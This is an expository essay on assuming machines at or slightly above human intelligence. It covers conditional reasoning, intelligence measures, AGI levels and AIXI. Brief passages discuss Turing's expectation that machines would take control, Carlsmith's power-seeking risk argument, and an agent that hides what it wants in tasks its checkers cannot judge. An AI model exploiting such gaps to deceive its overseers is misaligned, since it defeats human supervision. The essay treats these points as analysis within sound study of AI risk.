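# Assuming Machines at or Slightly Above Human Intelligence in AI Theory

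## What does it mean to assume human-level machines without predicting them?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often reason about a machine that is as intelligent as a person, or slightly more intelligent, without claiming that one exists or will be built by some date. They suppose that it exists and work out how it would act, whether people could supervise it, and what would happen to jobs. This is a working hypothesis, a statement accepted in order to derive its consequences, with no commitment to its truth. It has no agreed name, and "near-human assumption" is a convenient label. The assumption appears in many works, often as a single sentence before the main argument, and can't be credited to one founding text or author.

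Readers easily take such a supposition for a prophecy, partly because the same authors often make prophecies too, sometimes on the same page.

### Conditional, possibility, forecast

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted claims about future AI into types. One type, which they called scenarios, covers claims that certain outcomes will follow if certain conditions hold. Their example, which they trace to a 1994 work by the economist Robin Hanson, is about jobs. With a possibility claim and a forecast put next to it, it gives three statements:

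- **Conditional:** if someone builds a human-level machine that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- **Possibility:** such a machine could exist.
- **Forecast:** such a machine will exist by 2040.

If chip production collapsed or training methods stopped yielding gains, the forecast for 2040 would look hopeless. The conditional would be unaffected, because people who assert it aren't claiming anything about 2040. Someone who wants to challenge the conditional has to dispute the link between the machine and unemployment. They could argue that cheap machines would create new work for people as fast as they took over the old work, or that governments would restrict their use.

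Probabilities make the separation easy to see. Write H for the arrival of the machine by 2040 and U for mass unemployment. Then

P(U) = P(U given H) × P(H) + P(U given not-H) × P(not-H).

The conditional concerns only P(U given H), the probability of mass unemployment given human-level machines. If someone puts this at 0.6 and P(H) at 0.5 (both numbers are invented), the machines contribute 0.30 to the probability of mass unemployment. If bad news about chips then leads this person to cut P(H) to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.06. This person should now worry much less about 2040, even though P(U given H) is still 0.6.

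The drawback of this immunity is that the conditional gives no information about the world until its condition is met. Someone who accepts only the conditional has no reason to expect unemployment. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about models in general. Once an analyst uncovers a model's hidden assumptions, the model is no guide to futures in which those assumptions fail. Uncertainty goes up, although the narrower claim that remains is more likely to be true. They still count conditionals as predictions, because a conditional rules something out (here, a world with cheap human-level machines and nearly everyone in work). On this view, the theorist makes a prediction without predicting that such machines will exist.

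In elementary logic, "if H then U" counts as true whenever H is false. If no human-level machine were ever built, the conditional would therefore be true, but so would "if there is a human-level machine, everyone keeps their job". Theorists mean the stronger claim that U follows from H together with further premises, for instance about running costs and labour markets, by steps that readers can inspect.

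The claim that human-level machines are possible is weaker than the forecast that they will be built, which entails it. It doesn't imply when they will be built, nor does it establish the conditional that if they are built, they will cause unemployment. If someone proved that such machines were impossible, the conditional would not describe any actual future, but the reasoning from the machines to the unemployment could still be sound.

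One reason to assume human-level machines without predicting when they will arrive is that such forecasts have been poor. Armstrong and colleagues summarise a 2012 paper which found that predicted dates for AI varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. Forecasters can now extrapolate from a decade of steady growth in computing power, but they still have to guess how computing power turns into ability, which is harder.

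### All three in one radio talk

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, made all three kinds of statement in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951.

Turing based his case for possibility on the universality of digital computers. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, if it is programmed to calculate what that machine would do. If real brains are such machines, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that critics could challenge the argument's assumptions. It assumes that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. It also assumes that the computer has enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take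 a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day. He also admitted that nobody knew how to write the program.

Turing made his forecast later and more tentatively. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so that people would find it extremely difficult to tell whether a man or a machine was answering, but he said this was only his opinion. Near the end, he stated a conditional: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". He expected that we would feel greatly humbled as a species even if we kept such machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments.

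A year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had made a more specific forecast about a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. No program had managed this by 2000. A critic could fairly hold that against Turing as a forecaster, but it did not weaken the remark about humiliation or the universality argument, whose weak points, such as Eddington's objection, don't concern timing. Turing had separated these questions in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that he was not asking about the computers then available but "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well".

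A more recent work, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), combines a forecast with conditional claims that readers can assess separately. It sets out six premises that lead to a permanent loss of human control by 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable by then to build AI systems with certain dangerous abilities. Carlsmith assesses each later premise on the supposition that the earlier ones hold. He put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% in May 2022. Someone who thinks 2070 is far too early for such systems should lower that probability, but this disagreement doesn't reveal a fault in the reasoning about what the systems would do. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period.

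He adds that the date can affect how much people can learn about future systems from today's, a qualification that applies well beyond his own report. If human-level machines are five years away, they will probably resemble current ones, and experiments on current ones are decent evidence for the conditional. If they are eighty years away, they may not resemble current ones, and the experiments may be poor evidence. A late date doesn't count against the conditional, but it can leave people with less evidence for it.

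### The three parts of the assumption

The near-human assumption is the "if" half of a conditional, and it has three parts.

The assumed machine is general, meaning that it is roughly as capable as a person at most intellectual work. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, doesn't qualify because it can't do other intellectual work. Generality matters to the consequences because a program that only plays Go displaces very few workers, even if it plays far better than any person.

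The assumed machine is as intelligent as a human or slightly more so. It is not a superintelligence, which is a system far more capable than people in virtually all domains. Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as a superintelligence, and in particular about whether it must outperform large organisations as well as individuals.

Assuming machines at or slightly above human level means holding the capability gap at zero or a small positive number while working out the consequences. The gap is the machine's score minus the human score on some stated measure. The assumption doesn't require believing that machines would stop improving, only that the gap would change little over the period the argument covers. That is a modest assumption when asking whether a supervisor can check one day's work by the machine, but a strong one when asking who will govern in fifty years.

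Many of these arguments also rest on the assumption that the machine is an agent. By Carlsmith's loose definition, which is good enough for most purposes, an agent pursues objectives, guided by a model of the world. A person who wants to be in New York, buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack is acting as an agent. A machine that only answered questions could be general and at human level yet hardly be an agent in this sense, so a careful author states agency as a separate assumption.

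### Turing's supposition of 1951

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) is a nearly pure example of assuming human-level machines without predicting them. Turing gave the lecture on *The '51 Society*, a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester. Most of it argues that such machines are possible. He contended that people could build machines that would simulate the human mind very closely, make mistakes, sometimes say something new and interesting, and produce output worth about as much attention as a human mind's. He doubted that anyone could state this level exactly. He also described how a schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings might teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

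In the last paragraph of the lecture, Turing assumes "for the sake of argument" that the machines are a genuine possibility and considers the consequences of constructing them, without giving a date. Listeners who were unconvinced by the rest of the lecture could still follow this reasoning.

Turing expected that building such machines would meet great opposition, on religious grounds and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking started, he argued, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

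Of the consequences he lists, only the opposition follows from the existence of human-level machines alone. The struggle to keep up and the loss of control both depend on the further claim that the machines would soon pull ahead. That claim needs its own defence, and he gives it about a sentence in the lecture.

### Starting from AGI in 2026

Seventy-five years later, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took a similar approach at book-chapter length in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They examine AI progress beyond human-level AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". By AGI they mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman on many of them. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), as they define it, should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who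 spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should do so perhaps ten times faster.

The paper describes four routes between those two levels: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. It also lists things that could slow or stop progress along each route. The whole analysis is conditional on AGI having been achieved.

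Genewein and colleagues also make a forecast. They multiply yearly gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. But they allow that progress may hit its limits by the end of the decade and that AGI may take longer than a few years. If it does, most of the analysis of the four routes still holds, but not all of it. They concede that forecasts beyond a paradigm change are nearly uninformative, and a late AGI might well be the product of such a change and face different obstacles. Carlsmith's qualification concerns the same problem from the other direction.

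Like Turing, they assume a general machine that starts at human level, and they let the gap between machine and human intelligence grow. They have to, since growth is their subject. Writers on the technological singularity, a predicted break in human history caused by accelerating growth, usually in machine intelligence, study it too. I. J. Good and David Chalmers, for example, argued from machines at or above human level to an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and each gain makes the next one faster or larger. A theorist who holds the gap fixed sets that process aside for the time being, without affirming or denying it.

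### Holding the gap fixed as an idealisation

Theorists hold the gap between human and machine intelligence fixed, even though it will probably change, for the same reason that physicists study frictionless planes. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an idealisation as a deliberate simplification or distortion of something complicated that makes it easier to handle or understand. Philosophers distinguish two kinds, and the near-human assumption involves both. Leaving out the arrival date omits a feature that doesn't matter to the problem, and introduces no falsehood. Fixing the gap is more like assuming that a surface has no friction, because if machines are in fact improving, the theorist is knowingly assuming something false.

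The philosopher Ronald Laymon spelled out a condition under which a false assumption can still yield reliable conclusions. As a real system gets closer to the ideal one, its behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour. One can test for this by relaxing the assumption a little and seeing what happens to the conclusion. The unemployment conditional seems to pass, because an employer who would buy a machine that is cheap and does the job has even more reason to buy a slightly better one. The conclusion that people can supervise a human-level machine by checking its work can fail. If the machine becomes slightly better than its checkers, there might be 1% of tasks that they can no longer judge. If its errors fall at random, supervision gets about 1% worse. But if the machine is an agent with a reason to hide something, and it can tell which tasks the checkers cannot judge, it can put everything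 it wants to hide into that 1%. A small change in Δ then makes a large change in the result, so a conclusion that holds at exact equality may not hold just above it.

This test assumes that "slightly better" has a definite meaning. It does in a game like chess, where players have ratings. For general intelligence, we have to choose a scale for Δ and decide which humans H stands for.

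## How can "equal to" and "slightly above" human intelligence be made precise?

The near-human assumption is that the capability gap, Δ = M − H, is zero or slightly positive, where M is the machine's score on some measure and H is the human score. The measure must be able to score both people and machines, and a small difference in score should correspond to a small difference in what they can do. No measure of general intelligence proposed so far fully meets both requirements.

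### Legg and Hutter's universal score

The most general candidate is a measure proposed by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns an informal idea of intelligence, the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, into a single number. In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, two coins are tossed and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns the reward. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head will be right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a player who always guesses two. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

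An agent's score is its expected reward in every such environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E.

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of environments that a computer program could generate, chance events included, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
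- μ is one environment in that set.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The program runs on a "reference machine", a universal computer that the theorist picks beforehand.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

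The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial that also fits gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Weighting by simplicity likewise rewards agents, on average, for favouring the simpler hypothesis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for Legg and Hutter's formula. The disagreement matters because the weights can determine whether a person or a machine scores higher.

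On this measure, a machine equals a human if both have the same Υ. However, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that Υ is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the true value but never finish calculating it, so the definition doesn't directly provide a practical test. Υ also depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching to another universal computer can change an environment's K, and a change of 10 bits makes that environment's weight about a thousand times larger or smaller. That could reverse the ranking of two agents that do well in different environments.

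"Slightly above" is harder to make precise than "equal", because a tiny difference Δ in Υ can hide a difference in ability that an employer would quickly notice. Suppose the shortest program for an environment in which the agent audits company accounts is 1,000 bits long, which is surely an underestimate. The environment's weight is then about 10^(−301), so a machine that matched people everywhere else but was hopeless at auditing would have almost exactly the human score.

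Genewein and colleagues, whose 2026 paper starts from human-level AGI, use the score more loosely, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. It ends at AIXI, the incomputable agent with the highest possible Υ. They argue that a continuum makes exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence unnecessary, provided the two are far apart. They also suggest limiting the tasks to those of present and future human interest. That would give auditing a reasonable weight, but somebody would have to decide which tasks qualify.

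### Rungs and percentiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed an ordering that needs no formula. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives five grades of performance within one domain, meaning one class of problems:

- subhuman or infrahuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
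- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time;
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
- optimal: impossible to improve on.

"Equal to" human intelligence means par-human, and "slightly above" presumably means weakly superhuman. A weakly superhuman chess program would beat the world champion in most games, lose now and then, and never lose to an ordinary player. The two grades are far apart, and a machine as good as a strong professional falls between them, since it is well above par-human but still loses regularly to the best people in the field. Someone who assumes a "slightly superhuman" machine should therefore say whether it is slightly better than a typical person or slightly better than the best person.

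A machine can be optimal at a task without being superhuman at it. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a careful person already plays perfectly, so an optimal machine can do no better than draw against that person. For this reason, Arbital defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades machines by their percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a machine's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

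| Level | Performance on a task | A narrow system that they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
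| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

To count as a general system at a given level, a machine must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Competent AGI is the natural reading of "equal to a human", and Expert AGI is one reading of "slightly above". Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many the machine must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though they also perform unevenly.

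Percentiles describe rank, so equal steps in percentile needn't be equal steps in ability. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is about 1.0 above the 90th. Those nine percentile points cover nearly as much ability as the forty between the median and the 90th. Percentiles also can't distinguish between machines that surpass the best human. A machine that barely beats the world's best chemist and one that is centuries ahead of current chemistry both outperform 100% of people, so keeping Δ small in that range requires another scale.

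### From the median person to a large organisation

Genewein and colleagues equate their median-human AGI with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, but Competent is a much higher standard because it compares the machine only with people who have the relevant skill. The median adult in the world knows no Portuguese, so a machine that can translate a few phrases from a guidebook already beats the median human at translating it. To be Competent, it would have to match the median person who can translate Portuguese. Likewise, a machine could match the median human in surgery, tax law, crystallography and other specialised subjects with very little ability, but to be Competent it would have to be a passable professional in all of them.

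For superintelligence, they compare the machine with a large group of experts, so that they don't have to settle whether a million copies of one AI system count as an individual or a collective. This sets a much higher bar than level 5, which only requires beating people one at a time. They also considered an even higher bar, at which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results.

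"Slightly above human" covers a wide range between those two points. One system in that range is a machine that performs as well as a human expert, and no better, across a broad set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence. On any single task, somebody can match it, so Δ is zero against the relevant expert. But no individual is an expert physician, patent lawyer and structural engineer at once, so the machine is far above every actual person. A theorist who assumes a machine "equal to human experts" may therefore be assuming superhuman breadth without meaning to.

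### Rating gaps

Games provide a scale that doesn't run out at the top. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess, where it gives every player a rating based on results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Elo ratings can be used to predict a player's expected score from the gap between two players' ratings, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The higher-rated player's expected score is 64% with a gap of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400, while equally rated players each expect 50%. A theorist can then define "equal to" human intelligence as a gap of zero and "slightly above" as, for instance, a gap of up to 100 points in the machine's favor. Research on whether people can supervise stronger machines also uses gaps of this kind.

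A 100-point Elo gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, which is not necessarily a 64% chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. Over a hundred games, that score could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws. The weaker player wins 36 games in the first case and none in the second, which is a very important difference if a single defeat would be a catastrophe.

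The formula also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should score 76% against C. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings fits the results. In games where perfect play is easy, such as noughts and crosses, no machine can outscore a careful person, however capable it is at other tasks.

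Most intellectual work isn't a contest, though researchers can turn it into one by asking a judge to pick the better of two answers. The rating then depends on the judge. Suppose a person and a machine each submit a proof in a subject the judge barely understands. The judge will pick more or less at random, and the rating gap will be near zero even if one proof is right and the other is nonsense.

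### A person and a machine on three tasks

General intelligence involves many tasks, and combining them causes trouble even if every single score is beyond dispute. Take a person and a machine with these invented scores out of 100:

| Task | Person | Machine | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Drafting contracts | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Running a month-long project | 80 | 40 | −40 |

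Neither the person nor the machine dominates the other, since each scores higher on at least one task. If all three tasks count equally, the person averages 63.3 and the machine 68.3, so the machine is 5 points above human level. A manager who cares more about projects may weight the tasks 20%, 30% and 50%. The same scores then average 69 for the person and 60.5 for the machine, so the machine is 8.5 points below human level.

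The machine and the person come out exactly equal (Δ = 0) if the project counts for about 41% and the other two tasks share the rest evenly. A theorist could truthfully call this machine human-level, but it would be an odd stand-in for a human, because it would be far better than the person at proving theorems and nobody could leave it in charge of a project.

Other rules for combining the scores give other answers. The machine wins two to one if we count the tasks on which each is ahead, but it is 40 points short of human level if we judge it only by its weakest task. The Legg-Hutter score also depends on a choice of weights, but it weights tasks by their simplicity instead of the manager's preferences.

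Anyone who assumes a small Δ should specify which tasks their argument depends on, because the average gap can be small even when the gaps on individual tasks are large. The relevant gap is +50 for whether a person can check the machine's proofs, and −40 for whether the machine can replace a project manager.

### Which human, with which tools, and how reliably?

The human score H also depends on whom the testers recruit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult and scores them from 0% to 100%, with 100% counting as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that the abilities needed in real-world situations typically develop fully only in adulthood and with schooling. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the particular skill, such as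 lawyers for drafting contracts. A machine that drafts contracts as well as a second-year law student is well above the typical adult in the representative sample but below most of the lawyers. Whether it outperforms a well-educated adult depends on what that adult studied.

Access to tools can shift H even further. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing people and machines under identical conditions, including the same instructions and the same access to external tools. This makes the comparison fair but may not match how people work. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. To judge whether it is safe enough, we should probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because it would replace that driver.

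If the human may use any tool, including the machine itself, the machine can never score higher, because the person can at least copy its answer. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which people first build a superintelligence and then use it to solve the task. They rule this out by limiting their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010. Any comparison between humans and machines needs a similar cut-off, because better textbooks and software keep raising the human score.

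A machine's score also depends on who uses it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might only be Competent in practice because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work. A theorist who assumes a human-level machine should say whether it reaches that level when used by its developers or by an average customer.

Whether a machine equals a human also depends on the length of the job and the reliability required. Suppose that a machine completes each step of a job correctly with probability 0.99 and can't repair its mistakes. It will finish a job of 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, one of 22 steps 80% of the time and one of 69 steps half the time. The same machine can therefore handle jobs about three times as long if the required reliability is 50% instead of 80%. Suppose also that a person who checks the work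 along the way succeeds 80% of the time at any of these lengths. The machine is then better than the person on jobs shorter than 22 steps, about equal at 22 and worse on longer ones.

### The jagged profile of actual systems

Actual systems, like the machine in the three-task example, are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a profile researchers call jagged. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models, including ChatGPT, were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. They classed these models overall as Emerging AGI.

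Three years later, mathematics no longer looks like a weakness. Genewein and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's systems constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow (finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem), and another run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. They also cite AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Companies and developers announced these results themselves, and such announcements are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison with people. Even so, few human professionals could do any one of these things. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

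If progress continues in this uneven way, no machine will ever be at human level in every ability at once. By the time the weakest abilities reach the human median, the strongest will be far above it. Holding a single Δ near zero is therefore a bigger distortion than machines' improvement over time alone would make it. The order in which machines gain abilities can also matter. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with strong chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous, although its average might look unremarkable.

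### Is human level the wrong yardstick?

Some researchers think these efforts measure the wrong thing. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By that standard, humans aren't general. Software can predict someone's age and sex from an image of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he argues that people without computers couldn't learn to do either. He borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random but fixed order. The eye still sends the same information, but LeCun is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy.

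Yampolskiy concludes from his definition that true AGI is the same as superintelligence and that human-level AI falls short of it. He adds that if we average performance over all possible problems, the AI of 2020 was arguably already ahead of any individual human, at least if someone combined the separate programs into one agent. That claim is weaker than the rest because he doesn't calculate the average, and the three-task example shows how much an average depends on the weights.

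In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world and that we seem general to ourselves only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standards of a modern chess program, which isn't particularly hard to write. They conclude that a definition of general intelligence modelled on humans is inconsistent.

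Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits they handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

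Goldfeder and colleagues seem right about this, but most arguments that start from a human-level machine don't need humans to be general. They compare machines with people because people would compete with the machines for work or try to supervise them. If Carlsen's job were at stake, it would matter whether the program beats Carlsen, not where he ranks among all possible chess players. The alternative that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", also keeps a human reference point. It can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. That measure is useful, but the theorist still has to decide which tasks are important and which humans the machine has to exceed.

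The objection counts against treating human level as a natural boundary, a point where something special must happen. A theorist doesn't need such a boundary when the conclusion holds on both sides of it. Suppose reasonable people, using different weights, put Δ for some machine anywhere between −8.5 and +5. If an argument holds for every value in that range, nobody needs to settle which one is correct, but an argument that holds only below zero needs a more precise notion of human level. Arbital similarly argues that many difficulties in AI alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people intend, should appear well before full superintelligence, so it is better to name the particular ability that causes each one. Yampolskiy also says that an AI system could be dangerous without being general, if it surpassed humans in a few strategic domains.

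### Could anyone prove that a machine has reached human level?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because deciding whether a machine is intelligent is an undecidable problem. This means that no algorithm can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every machine.

The standard example is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can take an arbitrary program T and an input I and always determine whether T will eventually stop when it runs on I. Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. For intelligence they appeal to Rice's theorem, a more general result, but the same kind of construction works:

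1. Suppose that there were a perfect intelligence checker, which sorts all programs correctly into intelligent and not intelligent.
2. Take some program G that is intelligent.
3. For any T and I, write a new program that first runs T on I, throws away the result and then behaves exactly like G.
4. If T stops, the new program goes on to act like G and is intelligent. If T never stops, the new program never responds to anything and is not.
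5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

The proof is sound if intelligence depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties of the function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) computes. Alfonseca and colleagues describe it too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of the machine itself. For example, having exactly twelve internal states is a non-trivial property of a machine, but anyone can check it by counting.

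Intelligence probably depends on speed as well as on the quality of the answers. Few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a thousand years over each brilliant answer, but a fast chatbot that gave the same answers would qualify. Two programs can therefore compute the same function while only one of them is intelligent, so Rice's theorem no longer applies directly. Whether intelligence is decidable then depends on a more exact definition than anyone has agreed on.

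Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for every possible program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from establishing facts about a particular one. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that prints "hello" and stops is not intelligent. Engineers who have built one machine need to judge only that machine, and they can use what they know about how they built it.

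Testers can also ask the narrower question of whether a machine answers at least 900 of a given 1,000 questions correctly, taking no more than ten minutes over each. This is decidable for any machine, because the testers can run the machine, stop it when the time is up and count the correct answers, which takes a week at most. The tests that Morris and colleagues have in mind involve open-ended tasks and human judges, but they too consist of a finite number of trials.

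Passing such a test is evidence of general intelligence but can't prove it. Morris and colleagues note that testers can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To support the claim that it is one, testers have to keep adding new tasks, and they may still miss a failure. They can limit this risk with statistics. If they draw 1,000 questions at random from a large pool and the machine gets every one right, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 0.3% of the pool. This figure holds only for questions like those in the pool, and only if the machine behaves the same way after the test.

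## Why assume a near-human machine instead of a perfect reasoner?

Theorists can define a perfect reasoner exactly, but they have no fully satisfactory scale for saying that a machine is slightly above human level. Someone who wants clean results might therefore reasonably start with a perfect reasoner. The standard one is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. But assuming either kind of machine means assuming something false. AIXI has unlimited computing power and is not part of the world it acts on, and theorists who choose a near-human machine assume that it stays near human level throughout their argument.

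### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI takes turns with an environment, as in Legg and Hutter's setup, without knowing which environment it is in. Genewein and colleagues describe its method informally, and it comes to four steps:

1. Treat every environment that a computer program could generate, rewards included, as a hypothesis.
2. Give each one its Legg-Hutter weight to start with.
3. After each observation, update the weights by Bayes' rule. Environments that predicted the observation gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
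4. Take the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments at their current weights.

Write h for everything that has happened so far. AIXI then follows the plan π that maximises

Σ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ, h), summed over all μ in E,

where w(μ | h) is the current weight of environment μ, and V(π, μ, h) is the future reward that π can expect in μ. The theorist also has to fix a time horizon or a discount rate, which settles how much later rewards count.

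A plan specifies what to do after every possible observation, so it can include gathering information before choosing how to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIXI faces two buttons and considers two possible environments. The left button always gives 5 points. The right button always gives 10 points in environment A and nothing in environment B. A's program is two bits longer than B's, so A has a quarter of B's weight, 0.2 against 0.8. With a single press, the right button is worth only 2 points on average, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses, always pressing left gives 50 points. Trying the right button once and then staying with the better one gives 100 points in A and 45 in B, an average of 56. AIXI therefore tries the right button first, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

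No agent can beat AIXI on this weighted average, but some can beat it in particular environments. For example, a program that always presses left scores 50 points to AIXI's 45 whenever the right button gives no points. AIXI also starts knowing nothing about its surroundings, so Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison for a trained language model is an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

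No computer can run AIXI. Updating AIXI's weights requires determining what every program outputs next, but some programs run forever without any further output, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify all of them. A computer can get closer to AIXI's weights by running more programs for longer, but with brute-force methods, steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing computing power.

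### Chess before and after search trees

The online essay *unbounded analysis* uses the history of computer chess to explain why it is worth studying a machine that nobody can build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside it. He was right about the person, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's free choices keep interfering.

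In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. This tree of moves is finite because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from the endings, counting a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. The opponent's intentions make no difference, because the tree already contains an answer to anything they might do.

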